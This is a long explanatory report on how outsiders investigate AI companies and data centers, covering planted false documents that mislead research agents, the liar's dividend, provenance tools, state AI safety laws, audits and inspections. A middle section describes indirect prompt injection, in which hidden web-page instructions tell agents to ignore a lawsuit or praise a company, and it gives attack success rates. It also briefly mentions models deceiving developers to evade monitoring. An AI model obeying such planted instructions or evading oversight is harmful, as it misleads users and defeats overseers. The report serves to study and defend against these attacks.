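The false document could mislead the model without looking authoritative. GPT-5.4 gave the document's wrong answer on 84% of the questions it could otherwise answer when the document looked like a trade publication, 83% when it looked like an official audit, and 54% when it was a hedged post on an anonymous forum.

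Telling the agent to verify its evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to between 64 and 67, but the researchers wrote those instructions with this kind of trap in mind. When they gave the model all the records at the start, it got 91 right even with the false document among them. Investigators should therefore collect the permits or customs entries first and ask the agent to work out the answer from them.

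The test favored the false document because it was the only one that answered the question directly. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a direct, true report, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. But the evidence on questions about AI is often just as lopsided. A press release may give a site's chip count, while the evidence against it is spread over a permit, a satellite image and a data sheet. An agent could then reach a false conclusion without anyone planting a forgery.

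In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in longer reports. One misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from zero to an average of 54.7%. The document's position in the search results made little difference. Warning the agent in advance and having a second agent check the finished report each reduced the problem, but even together they did not eliminate it.

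Some newer agents are harder to deceive. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that modern search agents follow up and cross-check, so other evidence often reduces the influence of a single planted page. This protection weakens when someone can place coordinated false material in the results of many searches. Agreement between several pages is then weak evidence unless the investigator knows that the pages have different origins.

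### Hidden instructions

A web page can also contain commands for the AI system that reads it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate instructions from material it should only read. If a page contains an instruction to ignore a lawsuit or praise a company, an agent may follow it and give its user a distorted summary.

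A user may never notice that a web page contains instructions aimed at their AI agent. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional server data, and confirmed about 15,300 such instructions. Around 70% were in parts of the page's code that a browser doesn't display, so a person who opened the link to check the agent's work would see an ordinary page.

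Most of these instructions were not aimed at investigators. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation. Google also scanned the public web and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. It found few sophisticated attacks, but the number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

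An AI agent is unlikely to come across a planted instruction by accident, but a company that wanted to mislead it could put one on its own website, which anyone investigating the company would have to visit. In the main web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about one page in 124,000 contained an instruction. At that rate, an agent that opened 113 random pages would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding any. The real rate is higher, since the search looked only for known phrases. The estimate also assumes that the agent reads random pages, which investigators don't do.

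Measured success rates vary with the model and the test:

| Test | How often the model obeyed |
|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues: summarizing web pages, 13 models | Up to 8% for smaller models given plain text; 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was kept |
| Public competition: 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Later benchmark: up to 15 attempts per scenario | 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1; 24% to 53% for most models from other developers |

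The second row comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes its results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attempt, because competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The third row comes from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. Both tests involved coding, using software tools and operating a computer, so they don't directly measure how often an agent would misreport evidence.

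A low attack success rate can also make a model seem safer than it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a broader benchmark. Anthropic reports a rate of 4.8% for the same model on a later version of that benchmark with hundreds of new attacks. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker with 200 tries per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios, and in 18 when extra safeguards were added.

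When AI agents gather evidence, ordinary false statements seem to be a bigger danger than hidden commands. The best models now reject most hidden commands, but the research agents in the 2026 experiments often accepted plausible falsehoods. The tests differ too much to compare their percentages directly. Still, a filter that looks for commands would miss false documents that contain none, like the ones that misled the agents.

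### The liar's dividend

People can also benefit from fakes they did not make, because the existence of convincing fakes makes it easier to dismiss true evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a standard feature of modern conflict, but notes that governments dismissed inconvenient footage as staged long before AI.

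In one case from the Iran war, PolitiFact found that an X account had wrongly described a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran as AI-generated. After the Minab strike, users asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, about a real image of the destruction. For hours, its answers described the image as old and media reports as a hoax, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*.

Tools for detecting fakes can also help discredit real evidence. Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* describes a genuine video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop. One detector labeled it 96.9% AI-generated, and conspiracy theorists cited that number as proof that the video was fake. *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that people also publish technical-looking analyses, such as colored heatmaps, to discredit authentic images.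 Few readers can tell such analyses from real forensic work.

These cases show that people falsely call real evidence fake, but not how well the tactic works. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The experiments predate the newest video generators, so it may work better against video now.

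Investigations of AI companies mostly rely on written records and still images, which may be easier to dismiss as fake than video. So far, the companies generally haven't called the evidence fake. OpenAI and Oracle responded to SynMax's report of delays by saying they were on schedule, without disputing that the satellite images were real. A denial like this may be honest, so investigators shouldn't treat every denial as an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend by calling real evidence fake.

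A government can also reject open-source investigation as a whole. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of the Minab strike that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." According to GIJN, many news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, as the open-source evidence had suggested.

### WITNESS's argument

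The human rights group WITNESS argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind open-source investigation. Investigators have assumed that footage is more likely to be genuine if they can establish where and when it was filmed, that other people can repeat their steps, and that relying on open data protects them from bias.

The first of these is the most serious for people who check photographs. WITNESS's article for the Reuters Institute discusses a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajirish that Iranian state media released in June 2025. Some investigators matched the buildings to a real location and declared the video genuine, but AI detection experts saw blurring and odd movement that suggested manipulation. Nobody disputes that the strike happened, but the experts never agreed on whether the video was genuine.

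Finding the right location therefore shows only that the place is real, and other parts of the picture may still be fake. An AI-edited photograph of a real data hall could pass the same test. WITNESS acknowledges that this problem predates AI and that video generators still struggle to reproduce real places accurately.

WITNESS also tested chatbots on altered images. It edited a picture of a shopping center in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025 to make the building look intact, and added an October 2025 time stamp. Gemini's response described the shadows and street activity as consistent with the stamped time. Gemini mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the building still looked like that. ChatGPT gave possible coordinates for an entirely artificial video of the Gaza border.

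These are single examples, and WITNESS found that some answers improved when it repeated a test later. The examples are good evidence that a chatbot shouldn't verify an image by itself, but weaker evidence against open-source investigation, since a person who looked up the shopping center would have found news of the fire. WITNESS's points about repeatability and bias also apply mainly to investigators who let a chatbot decide. The problem of the Tajirish video also affects investigators who never use a chatbot.

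### Defenses and what they miss

Comparing images from several providers is a good defense against forgery. Planet and Airbus both had images of the damage in Bahrain, so a forger would have had to alter both companies' archives. Comparison is a weaker defense against withholding when one government can ask many providers at once to stop releasing images. It does not help against a roof or a convincing decoy, because every satellite records the same thing.

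Investigators can also insist on original files. An image ordered directly from a satellite company comes with a date and coordinates, and no outsider has had the chance to edit it. No company's archive would have contained the *Tehran Times* "after" image. But investigators can only order images if the archive is open, and Planet's was closed for much of the time the fakes were circulating. The owner of a phone can change the date in a photograph's file, and even an unaltered file can show a staged scene.

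Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record of where a file came from and how it was edited. Altering the record invalidates the signature. Many images have no such record, and a screenshot normally omits it, so a missing record proves little. A valid signature shows which device or company signed the file, but not whether the caption is true.

Watermarks have a similar gap. SynthID can identify images from Google's AI tools, but not those from a generator that doesn't use it. A positive result can also mislead. In the Bahrain case, the tool indicated that "all or part" of the image came from Google's AI. A genuine photograph sharpened with the same AI might also test positive, and a company could then dismiss it as a fake.

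People on the ground can see things that satellites can't. After the Minab strike, journalists used eyewitness videos to confirm the area and Farsi signs to identify nearby military buildings. An electrician at a data center might know that half the racks are empty. But witnesses can be mistaken, have a grudge or repeat what a manager told them, and they may lose their jobs for talking. One worker is also unlikely to know about every hall on a large campus.

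Publishing an investigation's method lets other people find mistakes and makes vague accusations of fakery less convincing, but it doesn't help if everyone repeats the same steps with the same forged document. Publishing the method may also show the subject which records to close, as China's 2023 restrictions suggest. Investigators can limit the damage by saving dated copies before they publish and letting an independent reviewer examine documents too sensitive to release.

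## When a published finding restrains anyone

An investigator may avoid being deceived, publish a true finding and still change nothing. Whether anyone behaves differently depends on who reads the finding and what they can do about it.

### What makes a finding a check

A published finding acts as a check when it can reach someone able to penalize the party being watched, and that party expects this to happen. Regulators and courts can penalize it, as can lenders, landlords, large customers and legislatures.

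The expectation matters because monitoring that nobody suspects may catch a violator but can't deter one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists detecting violations and deterring them as separate uses of verification, along with letting honest parties show that they comply. A rough measure of deterrence is:

Expected cost = chance that outsiders find the violation × chance that someone acts on it × cost if they do

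Suppose a developer breaks its own safety framework. As invented figures, say outsiders have a 30% chance of noticing and California's attorney general has a 20% chance of acting on what they find. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most $60,000. The fine applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $57,000 an hour. Even a certain fine of $1 million would cost such a company less than a day's revenue.

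A company may worry more about losing a government contract, losing its best researchers, or giving legislators a reason to write a stricter law. These consequences are hard to measure. So is deterrence, because when a company behaves well for fear of exposure, there is no case to study.

### From finding to changed conduct

The party under investigation is unlikely to change what it does until someone establishes a fact, publishes it, and gets a response from a person with power. Some of the documented cases got further through these steps than others.

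| Published finding | Response from someone with power | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gas turbines in Memphis | County permit for 15 | xAI removed turbines there but used others in Mississippi |
| Megaspeed's chip imports | US trade blacklist | Megaspeed needs a license to buy American technology |
| SynMax's forecast of construction delays | None known | None known |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | No known ruling | OpenAI defended its reading of its framework |
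| Gaps in Britain's register of government AI | Criticism from a parliamentary committee | The register grew from nine entries to 33 |
| American studies based on Chinese databases | Chinese providers cut off foreign users | Later researchers had fewer sources |

A change that follows a published finding may have another cause. xAI had applied for the Memphis permit before the photographs appeared, the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed before reporters named it, and British ministers had already promised a fuller register. The removal of turbines in Memphis is probably the best evidence that a published finding changed a company's conduct, though xAI may have moved some of the problem to a place that fewer people were watching.

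A watched party may also close its records, as the Chinese databases did, especially when that is cheaper than changing the conduct they reveal.

The turbines drew an official response partly because a permit system covered them. The delay SynMax found was just as visible from above, but falling behind schedule doesn't necessarily break any rule.

### Laws that give a finding force

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation without that exception, so a developer that sincerely misread its own promise could still be liable.

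A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Many of the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 may therefore not have required a report.

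Members of the public can report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review their reports as it does those from developers. Journalists can't get the developers' reports through a public records request because SB 53 exempts them. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names. Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it, cutting the top fine from $10 million and making assessments of models used inside a company confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

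New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

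New York's law could give investigators more to read, because a new state office may require developers to publish additional information, including after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Illinois will require a public version of each audit report, with sensitive parts removed. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the auditor must describe every departure from the law and that the developer has 30 days to publish the redacted report. A watchdog could compare that report with the company's own account.

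Only a state's attorney general can enforce any of the three laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Even with excellent evidence, an outsider can't sue and has to persuade an attorney general to act. Because most frontier developers do business in all three states, the outsider can usually approach three attorneys general.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a number that outsiders usually can't check. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

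Congress could also override the state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal to do so, which had not become law when AGORA collected it in July.

Older laws can be more useful to an outsider. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, and the NAACP used it to sue xAI over its turbines in Mississippi. Penalties can exceed $120,000 a day for each violation, so nine days of one violation can cost more than the maximum fine for violating SB 53. Even with a right to sue, outsiders aren't entirely independent of the government. The Justice Department has tried to end the NAACP's case.

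Securities law prohibits companies from deceiving investors about facts that matter to them. A false statement that a building is finished could violate it if the company knew the statement was false. A missed opening date is harder to sue over, because American law protects many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company warned investors about the specific risks. In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of exaggerating their use of AI.

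The commission also pays people whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million, giving them 10% to 30% of the money. Original information can include an analysis of public documents that reveals something not generally known, so an open-source investigator could qualify. Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, and a broken safety promise might count if customers had relied on it.

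### Checks that need access

Auditors, government testers, inspectors and whistleblowers can see things that no satellite image or public record contains.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | Buildings, shipments and public promises at many companies | Training runs, internal tests and motives |
| Auditors | Internal records and procedures | Anything outside the agreed scope |
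| Government testers | How a model behaves before release | How the company uses the model internally |
| Inspectors | Serial numbers and the machines present that day | Sites they don't know about |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden results and pressure from managers | Projects they don't work on |

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, accepted some of these checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

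The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has announced an auditor, but they will learn little from that about the quality of the audit.

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads an assessment firm, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or keep the worst risks out of the audit's scope. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the two-page accord.

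Illinois will require auditors to be free of financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Qualified auditors may be hard to find. According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, said that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models. This is a good reason for the delay until 2028 but a weaker reason to have no audits, because few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them.

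Government testers can examine a model that the public has never used. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for federal reviews of up to a month before a model's release, according to Newsday (2026). In August the government and leading developers agreed on a framework for these reviews, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework would not be public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release it. Some test details should stay secret, because they could help someone build a weapon or help a developer prepare for the test. But outsiders can't tell whether the government followed the basic rules unless they can see them.

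A whistleblower may be the only person who can show that a company knew a statement was false. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say the programs' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. SB 53's protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people in the company. An engineer who goes to a newspaper would need some other protection.

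Outside investigators don't need permission to begin, and the company they examine usually doesn't choose or pay them. They can also compare several companies over time, which an auditor hired by one company would have no reason to do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reported that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Its report, described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+.

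### Where to send an inspector

Inspectors can catch many more violators if they use outside findings to choose where to look. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centers, ten of them violate an agreement, and inspectors can visit 20 a year. If they choose at random, they will find an average of 0.2 violators a year, or one every five years. Now suppose outsiders flag 50 data centers, including five of the violators. Inspectors who visit 20 of those 50 will find an average of two violators in the first year, ten times as many. They should still make some random visits, because otherwise the five violators that nobody flagged would run no risk of being caught.

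In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, Iran. That December the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a likely uranium enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw more than 100 centrifuges, which no satellite image could have shown. The opposition group may have received its information from a foreign intelligence agency, so public sources may not deserve all the credit.

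For AI chips, inspectors could start with companies whose imports far exceed the capacity of their known data centers. Krawec also proposes confidential lists of all the hardware in a data center, modeled on the inventories that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. An inspector could compare such a list with Epoch AI's public estimate and ask about any large difference. Krawec rates the idea as hard to implement for now, because it needs an authority that can force companies to submit the lists.

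### Who pays the investigators

Investigators have financial and national interests of their own. Epoch AI and CSET share a major funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving helped start CSET in 2019 with a $55 million grant. Most of the funder's money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI and CSET do separate research, but losing this funder could hurt both.

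Epoch AI has also worked for a company it studies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open. The episode shows why an investigator should disclose such payments before publishing anything about the company, though it doesn't show that Epoch AI's data center estimates favor OpenAI.

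C4ADS has received money from foundations and the US government. The US Agency for International Development, for example, supported its research on wildlife smuggling by air. A government may prefer to fund research on its rivals. SynMax sells data to energy traders, investors and other clients.

These interests probably affect what a group investigates more than how accurate a particular finding is, and readers can't easily tell which investigations the group decided against. Funding from several sources with different interests helps, and so does publishing the reasons for choosing particular sites or companies.

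Wealthy companies can also make criticism expensive. In 2025 OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing, sent subpoenas to several nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, asking about their funding among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind these groups, and the Midas Project said it had no funding from him. Asking who funds a critic is reasonable, but a small organization may have to pay lawyers with money it needs for research.

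Most investigators also depend on a few satellite companies. Planet Labs sells images to American intelligence agencies and has withheld images of the Middle East at the US government's request. An investigator examining the government's conduct may therefore need images from one of its suppliers. European companies and the free Sentinel-2 images reduce this dependence somewhat, and investigators can use permits and customs records without any satellite images.

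### Whom they watch

Most of this work concerns American companies and Chinese buyers, partly because the United States has most of the known large data centers and aims its export controls mainly at China. Investigators also work where records exist in languages they can read. A reader who sees ten investigations of Chinese military purchases and none of another country's may wrongly conclude that only China's military is buying AI.

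The imbalance can also penalize openness. A company that builds in a county with online permits will face more questions than one that builds where officials publish nothing. Groups could reduce the problem by training and paying local investigators in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, where companies are building large sites. The work may be dangerous for them, since some of those governments tolerate little criticism.

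### When publication does harm

A mistaken accusation can do damage before anyone corrects it. A bank may close a small importer's account because of a headline, and the importer may be unable to clear its name without revealing confidential customer information. A large developer has lawyers and a press office, so the same mistake would probably hurt it less.

Investigators should ask the company for an explanation before publishing and report the innocent explanations they haven't ruled out. If a company might have rented its chips lawfully, they shouldn't write in the headline that it smuggled them. They should also send any correction to the officials, banks and news outlets that used the original finding, because few of them will check the page again.

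Accurate findings can be dangerous too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data center's location or computing capacity may reveal strategically sensitive information. A large campus's location is rarely secret, since neighbors can see it and its permits may be online. But a diagram showing which transformer supplies which hall would help a saboteur and add little to a public estimate of chip capacity. Investigators can leave out such details and still publish enough for others to check their work.

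Timing is harder when an investigator discovers a site or smuggling route that nobody else has reported. Publishing immediately may warn a smuggler, who could move a shipment within days. Giving the evidence only to officials avoids that, but then the public can't see whether they act on it. Computer security researchers face a similar problem with software flaws, and many tell the software's maker privately, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. An investigator of AI chips could similarly give officials a deadline. The officials would have time to act, and they would know that the public would later learn how long they had held the evidence.
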